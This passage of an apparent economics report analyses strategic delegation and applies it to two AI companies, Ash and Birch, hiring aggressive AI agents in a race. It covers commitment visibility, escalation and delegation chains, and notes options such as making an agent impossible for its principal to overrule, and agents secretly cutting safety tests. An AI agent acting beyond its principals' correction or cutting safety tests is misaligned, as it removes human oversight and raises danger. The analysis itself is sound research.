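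### Favorites and underdogs

Dixit's main result is that when two players are unequal, the favorite gains by committing to more effort than it would otherwise choose, and the underdog gains by committing to less.

By the formula above, a delegate who wins with probability s against an undistorted Birch spends s². If the prize is worth V to Ash and 1 to Birch, Ash's expected payoff is sV − s². When V is below 2, this is highest at s = V/2, so Ash does best with a delegate whose v = V/(2 − V).

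If the prize is worth 1.5 to Ash, Ash is the favorite. An undistorted delegate would win 60% of the time and earn Ash 0.54. The best delegate values the prize at 3, wins 75% of the time and earns Ash 0.5625. If the prize is worth only 2/3 to Ash, the best delegate values it at 1/2. Ash's chance of winning drops from 40% to 33%, but both sides spend less, so Ash's payoff rises from 0.107 to 0.111 and Birch gains as well.

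Under the sign rule, Birch responds to more effort from Ash by giving up ground if it thinks it is behind, and by defending its lead if it thinks it is ahead. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, saw some of this in an experiment. Favorites who moved first overcommitted, underdogs often made their best reply, and together they spent significantly more of the prize than they did without the commitment.

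Even with the right delegate, the favorite and the underdog in these examples each gain only about 4%, and the loss from a mistake is larger. Suppose the counselor believes the prize is worth 1.5 to Ash and recommends a delegate with v = 3, but the two companies are really equal. Ash then expects 0.188 instead of the 0.25 it would have expected with an undistorted delegate. This loss is almost three times the gain Ash hoped for, so if these are the only two possibilities, the counselor should be about 74% sure that Ash is the favorite before recommending this delegate. Heads of companies tend to think they are ahead, but Ash and Birch cannot both be ahead.

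Ash also shouldn't pick an overconfident delegate just to get an aggressive one. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), players overestimate how much their effort affects the result. A little more overconfidence makes them try harder if their overconfidence is low relative to the number of players, but makes them try less if it is high, presumably because they think they have already done enough.

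### Delegates who are paid out of the prize

Lawyers and lobbyists often take a share of what they win, which can make them less aggressive than their clients. The economists Kyung Hwan Baik and In-Gyu Kim brought delegation into the theory of contests in 1997. Baik recounts in *Equilibrium contingent compensation in contests with delegation* that he and Kim found total effort falls if both players hire delegates or if only the player who values the prize more hires one, and rises if only the player who values it less does. In their model, a player may also hire a delegate simply because the delegate is better at the job. Ash should treat this as a separate reason from wanting to change how aggressively its side competes. If an AI agent would run the program better than Ash's managers, Ash can have that benefit without making the agent any more aggressive.

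Karl Wärneryd showed in 2000 that both principals may be better off if they must use delegates whose effort they cannot observe. Suppose each delegate gets a third of the prize only if it wins, and pays for its own effort. Each delegate then spends 1/12 of the prize, where each principal would have spent 1/4. Each principal keeps two thirds of the prize half of the time, so it expects 1/3, compared with 1/4 if both had fought for themselves.

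The obligation is essential because a principal who hired such a delegate while its rival did not would expect at most 0.17. It also matters that the delegate bears the costs. But an AI agent spends Ash's money and needs no share of the prize, so Ash cannot count on it to hold back as a lawyer would.

### What to look for in an AI race

The counselor's best evidence of which case applies would be what Birch did when Ash sped up for a reason unrelated to Birch, such as an early delivery of chips. If both companies speed up when a better chip comes out, that is no evidence that either is responding to the other. The counselor could easily mistake this for strategic complements and conclude that Birch always pushes back.

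The counselor also has to look at more than one kind of response. Birch might buy no extra computing power but release sooner by cutting its safety tests, so its spending alone would make it look as if it were backing off. Birch might also respond in a different market. Bulow and colleagues show that a firm's action in one market can change its costs in another, and so change how rivals behave there. For example, a data center that Ash builds for the race may also lower its cost of selling cloud computing, and Birch may respond by cutting its own cloud prices.

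If the race is for a prize, the counselor needs to know how many companies have a serious chance, whether one of them is more likely than not to win, how much a lead in effort improves the odds, and whether the companies are trying the same approach. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, finds that Dixit's pattern holds across a large family of contests in which luck plays a part, as long as the contestants use the same technology. If Ash is scaling up a known method while Birch bets on an unusual idea, Birch may not push back when it is ahead, though Dixit's model predicts it would. Even when the pattern holds, it predicts the direction of the response but not its size.

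Evidence on most of this is likely to be thin. Only a few companies are in the race, they have good reasons to hide their plans and how they rate their chances, and a response that involves building a data center may take years to show. Ordinary industries have produced far more data, but the theory has not predicted behavior well there. Delbono and Lambertini discuss a 1999 study of executive pay in which Rajesh Aggarwal and Andrew Samwick tested the model with relative-profit contracts. The model predicts that when rivals' profits rise, managers' pay will fall in industries that compete on quantity and rise in industries that compete on price. They found that pay rose with rivals' profits in both.

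If the counselor thinks Birch is as likely to back off as to push back, and that either response would be equally strong, the possible gain and loss in the sign rule cancel out. The loss from the delegate's overshooting remains, so the counselor should recommend a delegate no more aggressive than Ash.

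## Checking whether the rival can see the commitment and whether it will last

Suppose the counselor is confident that Birch would slow down if it faced an aggressive delegate. Ash still gains nothing unless Birch knows about the delegate before making its own plans and expects Ash to keep the delegate.

### Why a secret contract may change nothing

In the output example, an aggressive manager benefits owner 1 only if firm 2 cuts its output. If firm 2 never learns of the contract, it has no reason to cut output, and owner 1 ends up worse off than with an ordinary manager.

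Owner 1's best secret contract sets α to 1 whatever firm 2 makes, because a manager with that contract replies exactly as the owner would. Firm 2 can work this out without seeing the contract, so both firms make 1/6, the same as if neither owner had delegated.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed this more generally. Secret contracts cannot change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing a delegate, such as getting them to work hard, and that the principal and the delegate have the same preferences over income and effort.

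Katz adds that these conditions typically fail, and that terms written for ordinary reasons may then commit the delegate as a side effect. Bloomfield (2018) mentions one such reason in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*. If costs swing unpredictably, an owner may pay a manager on revenue to spare the manager an uncontrollable risk. A rival who knows the industry could infer this without seeing the contract. So if Ash needs a somewhat aggressive delegate anyway, Birch may respond to that aggression without any disclosure, but won't respond to any more that Ash adds in secret.

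The counselor will often be unsure whether Birch will find out about the delegate. Suppose that Birch either learns of the delegate in time or goes on assuming there is none, and that the delegate knows which. With the output numbers, an α of 3/4 is worthwhile only if Birch is more than 53% likely to find out, while an α of 7/8 is worthwhile if the chance is above 27%. The delegate should therefore be milder when Birch is less likely to find out.

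### When the rival's information is slightly wrong

Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) shows that even a tiny chance of error in what the rival sees can wipe out the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) shows why, using a simple game in which a leader chooses high or moderate output and a follower then decides whether to back off.

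| | Follower backs off | Follower does not back off |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses high output | Leader 4.80, follower 2.40 | Leader 1.60, follower 0.80 |
| Leader chooses moderate output | Leader 6.40, follower 3.20 | Leader 3.20, follower 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader chooses high output, the follower backs off, and the leader gets 4.80. If the follower instead gets a report that is wrong 1% of the time, the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is one where the follower ignores the report and never backs off. The leader then chooses moderate output and gets 3.20. The high-output outcome is no longer an equilibrium because a follower who was certain of high output would treat a report of moderate output as a mistake and back off anyway, so the leader could switch to moderate output and get 6.40.

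van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomizing. If the players may randomize, there is always another equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when errors are rare. In the example with 1% errors, the leader chooses high output 99% of the time. A follower who gets a report of moderate output can't tell whether the leader or the report is the exception, so it backs off about half the time. The leader expects 4.78. Even if reports are wrong 10% of the time, it expects 4.60.

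Huck and Müller tested this with 120 economics students, who played five rounds for money with a new partner in each. When reports were wrong 1% of the time, 13 of the 20 leaders chose high output in the first round and 19 did in the last. When reports were wrong 10% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in the last round 12 of the 13 followers who got a report of high output backed off. This is good evidence that commitment can work despite some error once people have practice. But Ash and Birch may race only once, so the first round is probably the better guide to what they would do. In that round, most leaders facing 10% errors didn't choose high output.

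It may be a bigger problem if the rival incurs a cost to observe the commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small observation cost leaves all players with the same payoffs as if the follower could see nothing. If Birch is sure what it would find, it has no reason to incur the cost of looking, and if Birch isn't looking, Ash has no reason to go through with the commitment. The paper also finds that commitment becomes valuable again if the players are less than fully rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) found an equilibrium with randomized strategies that preserves the full value of commitment in a contest where the second mover can choose how precise a signal to acquire at a cost. Theory doesn't settle whether costly observation undermines commitment, but Ash can avoid the problem by giving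 Birch the evidence at no cost to Birch.

### When a secret delegate can still help

In the output game, owner 1 would earn more by secretly undoing the contract once firm 2 has cut its output. Schelling's example with Row and Column is different, because once Column has picked I, Row and the delegate want the same thing. Row then has nothing to gain by secretly undoing the appointment, so Column has less reason to suspect that Row has done so.

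*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2004) is about two-player games in which only one side can delegate and the other side cannot see the contract. Koçkesen and Ok found that, in quite general conditions, a principal may still delegate for purely strategic reasons. Under some reasonable restrictions on how the other side interprets and responds to unexpected moves, strategic delegation is the only equilibrium outcome.

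In Schelling's example, suppose Row has to pay 2 up front for a delegate, and Column sees the payment but doesn't know what the delegate wants. If Column picks II, Row gets at most 1 − 2 = −1, when it could have had 1 without a delegate. Row must therefore expect Column to pick I, which makes sense only if the delegate would answer II with i, so Column can infer the contract from the payment.

But this works only if Row could easily have done without a delegate. Bloomfield doubts that strategy determines whether the owners of large public companies have executives, so a rival learns little from seeing them hire one. The same will be true of AI agents if companies routinely use them to save money.

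Repetition can also help the rival see the commitment. Fershtman and Judd argued that managers who compete repeatedly can learn each other's incentives from their actions. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, later found that the benefit of secret delegation depends on whether the game may be repeated, how likely the rival is to observe the delegation, and whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions.

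In the output example this could happen quickly. Suppose each firm sets its output every month in response to what the other produced the month before, and owner 1 secretly sets α at 3/4. In the first month the owner earns 0.004 less than before. Firm 2 cuts its output in the second month, and by the end of the third the owner is ahead overall. Software that learns by trial and error could respond the same way, even with no information about contracts. An AI race offers fewer chances to learn, because a company may make only a handful of large decisions before the race ends.

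### Softening the delegate afterwards

Owner 1 might change the contract after firm 2 has seen it. Suppose firm 2 sees an α of 3/4 and irreversibly commits to producing only 1/8. Owner 1 could then earn an eighth more if its manager produced 3/16 instead of 1/4. It can share the extra profit with the manager, who then has no reason to object. If firm 2 foresees this, it won't cut back to 1/8, and both firms produce 1/6 again.

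Owner 1 would want a less aggressive manager even if firm 2 had ignored the contract and kept producing 1/6, because the owner's best reply to 1/6 is 1/6. So whether or not the rival cuts its output, the principal will later wish it had a less aggressive delegate. The counselor should assume that Ash will feel this temptation and that Birch knows it will.

The commitment fails if owner 1 can soften the contract in secret, or so late that firm 2 can no longer respond. Owner 1 wouldn't want to soften it publicly before firm 2 has chosen its output, because firm 2 would respond by producing more.

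Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, asked whether announcing a contract publicly is worthwhile when the principal can always renegotiate it in secret. In their model, where delegates know things about themselves that the principals don't, an announcement can still influence the rival. Whether it does depends on the same two factors as the sign rule: how the rival's action affects the principal, and whether the actions are complements or substitutes. But this is an exception. Ritz reviewed the replies to Katz and Bagwell and concluded that visibility may be less of a problem than Katz and Bagwell suggested, but that the assumption that nobody can renegotiate the contract remains crucial.

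Ash could also publish an aggressive contract and privately tell the delegate to be less aggressive. The delegate follows the private instruction, so Birch must again guess at a secret contract. Showing Birch the public contract therefore achieves little unless Ash can also show that the delegate has no other instructions.

An honest counselor might help here. If Birch trusts the counselor never to lie, the counselor can say that it knows of no side instruction. This helps only if Ash could not have given one without the counselor knowing. If the counselor does know of a side instruction, it can't deny it, and declining to answer will probably reveal that the instruction exists.

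### Evidence from executives' pay

American companies routinely departed from the pay plans they had voluntarily disclosed between 1993 and 2003, according to a study by Morse, Nanda and Seru that Bloomfield cites. In 2006 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to publish how they determined their top executives' pay, including the performance measures they used. A board could still depart from its plan, but it would now have to explain why in public.

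Bloomfield used this change to test the theory on data from 866 companies from 2002 to 2009. If owners use pay to make rivals back off, they should tie managers' pay to revenue once rivals can believe what they read about it, and only in industries where actions are strategic substitutes.

Before the rule, about 15% of companies in industries with strategic substitutes tied some of the chief executive's pay to revenue. In the first year under the rule, roughly another 10% did so for the first time. Over 15% of companies with above-median market shares, which have the most influence on their rivals, made this change, compared with under 7% of the rest. Bloomfield found no similar pattern in industries with strategic complements.

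The timing fits too. Companies whose financial year ended in December had to comply in 2006, a year before the others. Among the larger companies in industries with strategic substitutes, the use of revenue-based pay rose by 10 percentage points in 2006 at those that had to comply that year and didn't change at the rest. The rest saw a rise of about 12 points in 2007, when they had to comply.

Bloomfield also looked at what companies produced. When a company adopted revenue-based pay, its production costs were about 5% higher, whether or not rivals could read the contract. In industries with strategic substitutes, a one-standard-deviation rise in rivals' use of disclosed revenue-based pay was associated with a 2.6% fall in a company's production costs, but undisclosed contracts showed no sign of an effect.

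This is the strongest field evidence that visibility matters, though Bloomfield calls the results on production only suggestive. Industries with strategic substitutes are hard to identify, but three ways of classifying them gave similar results. A bigger reservation is that only 21% of the larger companies in these industries used revenue-based pay in 2006, so most passed up the supposed opportunity. It is also unclear whether these industries gained, because Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, found that the change coincided with more spending on production and lower margins.

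Few American companies published the details of their managers' contracts before a regulator required it, even though Bagnoli and Watts describe a 2008 model in which owners disclose them voluntarily if disclosure is cheap enough. Bloomfield's explanation is that rivals would not have found the disclosures credible. Birch would have similar reasons to doubt a press release from Ash.

The earlier finding that executives' pay rose with rivals' profits suggests instead that owners want gentle managers. In *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, an early version of their 1999 study, Aggarwal and Samwick (1996) examined pay at large American manufacturers in 1993 and 1994. In an industry of median concentration, an executive's pay rose by about 4 cents for every extra $1,000 that the company's shareholders earned, and by about 16 cents for every extra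 $1,000 that they would have earned at the rivals' average rate of return. Higher rival returns lowered pay only in roughly the most concentrated 4% of industries.

Bloomfield objects that these results come from comparing industries, with no rule change to help separate strategy from other causes. The data also come from a period when, if Bloomfield is right, rivals had little reason to believe what companies disclosed about their pay plans. If so, contracts meant to soften competition shouldn't have worked either, and something else may explain why pay rose with rivals' returns.

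### What Birch could check about an AI agent

Some company decisions last much longer than others. Vroom (2006), in *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry*, says a reorganization is usually as costly to reverse as a major building project, while companies change pay schemes more often and decide on output from day to day. But even reorganizations may not last long. Vroom notes that the electronics company Philips went through seven large ones between 1970 and 2000.

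Much of what makes an AI agent aggressive is easier to change than a pay scheme. The time estimates in this table are rough.

| What Ash shows Birch | What Birch can check | How quickly Ash could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompt, meaning its written instructions | What the text says, but not whether the agent is using it or has other instructions | Seconds |
| The model's weights, meaning the learned numbers that determine how it responds | How the model behaves in Birch's own tests, if Ash hands over a copy | Minutes to switch models, longer to retrain one |
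| A board resolution giving the agent authority | The wording, and whether any outsider can enforce it | One board meeting, unless someone else must consent |
| A large non-refundable order for chips | The supplier's confirmation, and later the data center itself | Months, and at a heavy loss |

A prompt is the weakest evidence of a commitment because Birch would have to trust Ash about which prompt the agent is using, and Ash could replace it at any time.

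Weights are harder to fake, but Ash probably won't want to give a competitor a copy. Ash could instead publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which would let an inspector confirm later that the file hadn't changed. Birch couldn't learn from the fingerprint how the model behaves or whether it is running Ash's program. If the agent is a commercial model that Birch can also rent, Birch can test it, but without knowing Ash's instructions. If the tests show that the model does whatever its principal currently wants, Birch learns that Ash can call it off at any time.

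Birch most needs to know who can overrule the agent. Ash might sign a contract with its cloud provider under which only the agent can cancel orders for the next two years. Birch could read the contract, and Ash could not end it alone. But Birch would still have to find out what the provider would charge to release Ash, and whether Ash's head could replace the agent. Ruling out both would make the commitment more believable, but leave Ash less able to correct a bad agent.

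Birch will probably see part of what the agent does and miss the rest. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, studies games in which a rival can observe some aspects of a player's actions but not others. If Birch can see how many chips Ash buys but not how long Ash tests its systems, Ash can make a commitment about chips only. A counselor who works out the gain should include Birch's response to the chips, and leave out any response to shorter tests that Birch can't see. An agent that cuts tests in secret adds to the danger without making Birch back off. (If the two companies' agents could read each other's code, Birch might be able to check more.)

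### A checklist for the counselor

If the answers to these questions would not satisfy a suspicious rival, the counselor should treat the delegate as secret and normally recommend one no more aggressive than the principal.

1. What would the rival actually see: the delegate's incentives, its authority or only its conduct?
2. Would the rival see this before making its own hard-to-reverse decisions, and without having to pay to look?
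3. Does anyone other than the principal vouch for the evidence, and what would they lose if it were false?
4. Who could soften or replace the delegate once the rival had backed off, and would the rival find out in time to respond?
5. Could a private instruction override the public one?
6. If the rival can't see the contract, does it have some other reason to expect an aggressive delegate, such as a costly appointment that would otherwise make no sense?

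## Predicting what happens when every side follows the advice

Suppose the checks so far favor an aggressive delegate for Ash because Birch would back off, Birch can see the delegate in time, and Ash could not quietly soften it later. Birch's counselor can run the same checks on a delegate for Birch, and if the two companies are alike, it will reach the same answer.

### What each side gets

Return to the output market with a = b = 1 and c = 1/2. When the owners set α1 and α2, firm 1 makes (2 − 2α1 + α2)/6 units and earns (α1 + α2 − 1)/6 on each of them. Owner 1's profit is therefore

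(α1 + α2 − 1)(2 − 2α1 + α2)/36,

which is highest when

α1 = 1 − α2/4.

Against an undistorted manager (α2 = 1), this gives 3/4, the best choice for an owner who delegates alone. If both owners follow the rule, each ends up choosing 4/5. Each firm then produces 1/5, the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5, and each owner earns 1/50 instead of 1/36, a loss of 28%.

The table shows the profits, in units of 1/900, if each owner can choose only an α of 1 or 4/5.

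| | Owner 2 sets α at 1 | Owner 2 sets α at 4/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 sets α at 1 | Owner 1 earns 25, owner 2 earns 25 | Owner 1 earns 16, owner 2 earns 28 |
| Owner 1 sets α at 4/5 | Owner 1 earns 28, owner 2 earns 16 | Owner 1 earns 18, owner 2 earns 18 |

As in the made-up payoffs for Ash and Birch, the aggressive option is better for owner 1 whichever kind of manager owner 2 has. It yields 28 rather than 25 if owner 2's manager is undistorted, and 18 rather than 16 if that manager is aggressive. Once owner 1 learns that owner 2 has the same counselor, owner 1 can expect owner 2's manager to be aggressive. The counselor should then lower its forecast from 28 to 18 but still recommend the aggressive option.

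Whether the rival also delegates affects only how aggressive the manager should be, and this makes little difference to earnings. An owner who expects to be the only one to delegate should choose 3/4, while one who expects the rival to delegate too should choose 4/5. Choosing 3/4 against a rival who chooses 4/5 earns 17.9 instead of 18.

### Why the replies settle down

In this model, the more aggressive the rival's manager is, the milder one's own should be. When the rival's α falls, the best α rises by a quarter as much. The two sides therefore don't escalate by answering each aggressive delegate with a more aggressive one.

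The same numbers describe Ash and Birch if speed replaces output. Suppose they take turns choosing the best α against the other's latest choice.

| | Ash's α | Birch's α | Ash earns | Birch earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Ash appoints a delegate | 0.75 | 1 | 28.1 | 14.1 |
| Birch replies | 0.75 | 0.813 | 18.5 | 15.8 |
| Ash adjusts | 0.797 | 0.813 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
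| Where the replies settle | 0.8 | 0.8 | 18 | 18 |

Birch's reply is milder than Ash's opening move because Ash's delegate has already slowed Birch down. When Ash slows down, each unit of Birch's speed becomes worth more. But Birch now has fewer of those units, so it gains less from pushing Ash back.

Nearly all the damage to Ash comes from Birch's first reply, which lowers Ash's payoff by 9.7 and raises Birch's by only 1.8. A counselor should therefore warn Ash about that reply rather than about an endless spiral. A counselor who predicts a spiral may lose credibility when it doesn't come, even though Ash will have lost more than a quarter of its original payoff.

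### When Birch's choice depends on Ash's

The aggressive delegate is better for Ash in both columns, but Ash can rely on that comparison only if Ash's choice doesn't affect Birch's. Let r be the chance that Birch delegates if Ash does, and s the chance that Birch delegates if Ash doesn't. Ash then expects 28 − 10r from delegating and 25 − 9s from not delegating.

If Birch is equally likely to delegate whether or not Ash does (r = s), delegating is always better for Ash. If Birch would never delegate first (s = 0), Ash should delegate only if the chance that Birch follows is below 30%. If Birch has a 50% chance of delegating even when Ash doesn't, Ash should delegate unless doing so raises that chance above 75%. The counselor therefore needs to find out whether Birch has already decided or is waiting to see what Ash does.

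This is harder when the counselors are copies of one AI model. Ash's counselor might reason that Birch's counselor, being a copy, will probably make the same recommendation. If the copies agree with probability k and both companies follow their advice, Ash can expect 28 − 10k if its counselor recommends delegating and 16 + 9k if its counselor recommends against it. Recommending against delegation looks better once k is above about 63%.

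Decision theorists have long disagreed about this kind of reasoning. Evidential decision theorists would let the counselor treat its own advice as evidence about its copy's advice. Causal decision theorists would object that its advice to Ash can't change what Birch hears, so it should still recommend the better row. A counselor that relies on the evidential argument should say so, because the head of Ash may not accept it.

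*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute by treating the provider of the advice as the player. In its model, many pairs of clients play the same game at once, and each provider wants the highest total payoff for its own clients. If each provider advises clients on only one side of the game, the equilibria are the same as in the original game. For example, a provider that advises only companies in Ash's position would still recommend delegating. New outcomes can appear only when a provider advises clients on both sides, because some of its clients then face each other.

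With the payoffs from the first table, a provider in this model that advised more than a third of the companies on each side would tell all its clients to hold back, whatever the other providers did. But it would no longer be a loyal counselor, because it would give up some of Ash's payoff to raise Birch's. Its clients would also have a reason to leave. If it advised 90% of the companies and the rest followed a more ruthless provider, its clients would average 24.1 and the ruthless provider's clients 27. Shaki and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large provider's clients always do worse than a small rival's in a prisoner's dilemma of this kind.

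### More companies in the race

Suppose n firms compete and each owner appoints a manager. If b = 1, each manager expands output until it equals the price minus the cost the manager perceives.

If firm 1 adds one unit and the price falls by d, each of the other n − 1 firms cuts its output by d, so total output rises by 1 − (n − 1)d. The price falls by as much as total output rises, so 1 − (n − 1)d = d, which gives d = 1/n. With more rivals cutting output, firm 1's expansion lowers the price less.

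Owner 1 therefore wants its manager to expand until q1 = n(p − c), whereas an undistorted manager would stop at q1 = p − c. At any given price, each firm produces as much as n undistorted firms would. All n firms together produce as much as n² undistorted firms, so two firms with aggressive managers produce as much as four undistorted firms, and five produce as much as twenty-five.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, give each firm's profit as n(a − c)²/(n² + 1)² when every firm delegates, compared with (a − c)²/(n + 1)² when none does. The next table compares this with what an owner would earn as the only one to delegate, or as the only one not to while the others keep the contracts they would have had if everyone delegated. All figures are percentages of the owner's profit when nobody delegates.

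| Number of firms | Only this owner delegates | Every owner delegates | Every owner but this one delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 113% | 72% | 64% |
| 3 | 133% | 48% | 36% |
| 5 | 180% | 27% | 15% |

The likely result is worse when there are more competitors. An owner who shows restraint also loses more, keeping only 15% of its original profit against four aggressive rivals.

The managers don't become more aggressive. With the example's costs, the best α is 0.8 for two or three firms and about 0.85 for five. Someone inspecting one contract at a time would see milder instructions in the industry that suffers more.

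Delegation can also leave every side worse off in a race for a prize. In Kräkel and Sliwka's contest, it lowers each firm's expected payoff by 40% when three equal firms compete but does not change it when there are only two, so an industry can fall into the trap when a third serious competitor arrives.

### Delegates who appoint delegates

An AI agent can start other agents and give them instructions. Suppose each of two owners appoints a director, and each director then appoints a manager to choose the output. Everyone sees the appointments at one level before anyone makes those at the next.

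Each director behaves as an owner did before and aims for an output of 2(p − y), where y is the cost the director perceives. If firm 1 adds a unit and the price falls by d, firm 2 now cuts its output by 2d. The price therefore falls by 1/3, compared with 1/2 when the owners appointed managers directly. This makes expansion more attractive to owner 1, who aims for an output of 3(p − c). Each further layer raises the multiple by 1.

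With k layers of delegates, each firm produces (k + 1)(a − c)/(2k + 3) and earns (k + 1)(a − c)²/(2k + 3)². The profits below were calculated for this report from these formulas and are again in units of 1/900.

| Layers of delegates | Each firm makes | Each owner earns | α in the owner's own instructions | α of whoever chooses the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 25 | None | 1 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
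| 2 | 0.214 | 13.8 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.222 | 11.1 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

With three layers, the owner's instructions almost match its real goal, but each layer distorts that goal a little further, and the agent choosing the output ignores a third of the cost. A counselor who checks only what Ash tells its first agent could conclude that Ash's program is hardly aggressive.

"Escalation" is a fair description here. Starting from one layer each, an owner who adds a second layer raises its profit from 18 to 18.75 and cuts its rival's to 12.5. The rival then does better by adding a second layer too, which leaves each with 13.8. Both then have a reason to add a third. Koray and Sertel (2022), in *Limit theorems for recursive delegation equilibria*, proved that each owner in this kind of market gains by lengthening its chain. As the chains grow, total output approaches the level best for society,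 and each owner's own instructions approach the true profit function.

Their result assumes that extra delegates cost nothing, which matters because the gain from each added layer shrinks quickly. The first layer raises the profit of the owner who moves alone by 12.5%, the second by 4.2% and the third by 2.1%. A human director's salary could easily stop the process after one layer, but another AI agent may cost almost nothing. Secrecy could stop the process instead, since a new layer changes the rival's behavior only if the rival's side can detect it.

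Companies can reach a similar result without appointing anyone. In *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (Allaz and Vila, 1993), two producers can sell some of their output before they make it. A producer that has already sold part of its output loses nothing on that part when the price falls, so it wants to produce more, and its rival responds by producing less. Both producers therefore sell in advance and end up worse off than if neither had. With enough rounds of advance selling, the outcome approaches perfect competition. Ash might turn down the aggressive agent and still do much the same thing by signing next year's customers early.

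### Misleading one's own software

The trap described so far requires public contracts, so it looks fragile given Katz's argument about secret ones. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) found the same trap even when neither company shows the other anything.

In the model, each company tells its own software what a unit costs to make. The software then chooses output each round, learning from what both companies produced in earlier rounds. It minimizes regret, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as any fixed output would have done against the rival's actual choices. The software measures its performance using the cost its user reported, so a user who reports a false cost has in effect hired an aggressive manager.

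Kolumbus and Nisan happen to use the same example. A user whose rival is truthful does best by reporting a cost of 3/8 instead of 1/2, and when both users choose their reports strategically, both report 2/5. Managers with an α of 3/4 and 4/5, respectively, perceive these same costs, so the profits are the same as before.

No contract is necessary because firm 2's software responds only to output. When firm 1 overproduces for long enough, the software learns that producing less is more profitable. A human rival who suspected a secret contract would ask whether owner 1 had really signed it, but the software doesn't take firm 1's reasons into account. Owner 1 also wouldn't gain for long by correcting its report once firm 2 had cut back, because firm 2's software would gradually learn to produce more again.

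This result fits bidding or pricing software better than an AI race, which offers fewer chances to learn. An agent built on a language model might also reason about why a rival is overproducing, which would bring back the problem of secret contracts. Still, a counselor can't assume Ash is safe from a two-sided loss just because neither company publishes its instructions.

Kolumbus and Nisan also found games in which misleading one's own software has quite different results. In one, the first player has an option that is better for it whatever the second player does. If the first player reports its payoffs honestly, its software always picks that option and the player earns 2. If it overstates the value of its other option, its software will use that option too, and the second player's software responds in a way that benefits the first player. When both players misreport in their own interest,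 their payoffs approach 3 and 4, which is better for both than reporting honestly.

Another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games resembles matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. When both players report honestly, their average payoffs are 1/5 and 1/3. The first player can raise its average to 1/3 if only it misreports. When both have settled on their best misreports, the averages return to exactly 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in every two-by-two game of this type. The counselor would then be recommending a lie that leaves its player no better off than if both sides had been honest.

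So when both sides follow the advice, the result can be a loss, a gain or no change, depending on the game. When firms compete on price, both owners gain because both choose softer managers. If Ash doesn't know which kind of game it is in, knowing that Birch will get the same advice isn't enough for it to judge whether that is good news.

### When one side still comes out ahead

The two-sided loss in the output market also depends on the firms having similar costs. Kolumbus and Nisan show that a firm with low enough costs can push its rival out of the market even when both users misreport. If firm 1's cost is 0.5 and firm 2's is 0.7, honest reports lead both to produce, and firm 1 earns 0.054. With strategic reports, firm 1 produces just enough to bring the price down to 0.7, firm 2 stops producing, and firm 1 earns 0.06, about a tenth more.

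A better product can have a similar effect without driving anyone out. In *Our product is unique* (Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo, 2021), owners hire managers who overestimate how much their product differs from the rival's. Such managers worry less about the rival's output and produce more. Suppose customers would pay up to 10% more for firm 1's product, and each extra unit a firm produces lowers its rival's price nine tenths as much as its own. By the paper's formulas, when both owners hire such managers, firm 1 earns about 5% more than it would if neither did, and firm 2 earns about a third less.

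The order of decisions can also matter. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos consider owners who set their managers' incentives at the same time, before the managers choose output in turn. The first manager's owner leaves its manager's incentives undistorted, while the other owners make their managers aggressive, the last one most of all. In the two-firm example, allowing the owners to delegate raises the second owner's earnings from 14.1 to 18.75 and lowers the first owner's from 28.1 to 12.5. The company that would normally lead therefore has the most to lose if delegation becomes common.

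A counselor who relies on one of these exceptions needs evidence that its own company has the lower costs, the better product or the later move. If both counselors believe this about their own companies, both will recommend the delegate and at least one will be wrong.

### Faithful agents are not enough

Ash and Birch could run into trouble even if, instead of giving their delegates distorted goals, they used agents that want exactly what they want. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) shows why. It distinguishes problems of control, where an agent fails to act as its principal would like, from problems of cooperation, where the agents do what their principals want but work badly together.

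Their proof uses a prisoner's dilemma like this one.

| | Birch's agent tests fully | Birch's agent cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ash's agent tests fully | Ash 0.99, Birch 0.99 | Ash 0, Birch 1 |
| Ash's agent cuts tests | Ash 1, Birch 0 | Ash 0.01, Birch 0.01 |

Each agent shares its principal's preferences perfectly and always makes the best reply, so both cut their tests and each company gets 0.01. A company gains 0.01 by cutting tests if the other tests fully, but when both cut, each is 0.98 worse off than if both had tested fully. Sourbut and colleagues show that some choices of payoffs make the loss arbitrarily close to total, even though control is perfect.

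This can also happen even when the two sides have nearly the same interests. Suppose Ash and Birch each choose to test for between 2 and 100 days. Both get a point for every day of the shorter test, and the company with the shorter test takes two points from the other for releasing first. Both would much prefer that they each test for 100 days rather than 2. But if they agree on any length above 2 days, each can gain a point by testing one day less, so the only stable outcome is 2 days. This is a version of the traveler's dilemma, which Sourbut and colleagues use to show that the loss can approach the maximum even as the two sides' preferences become almost identical.

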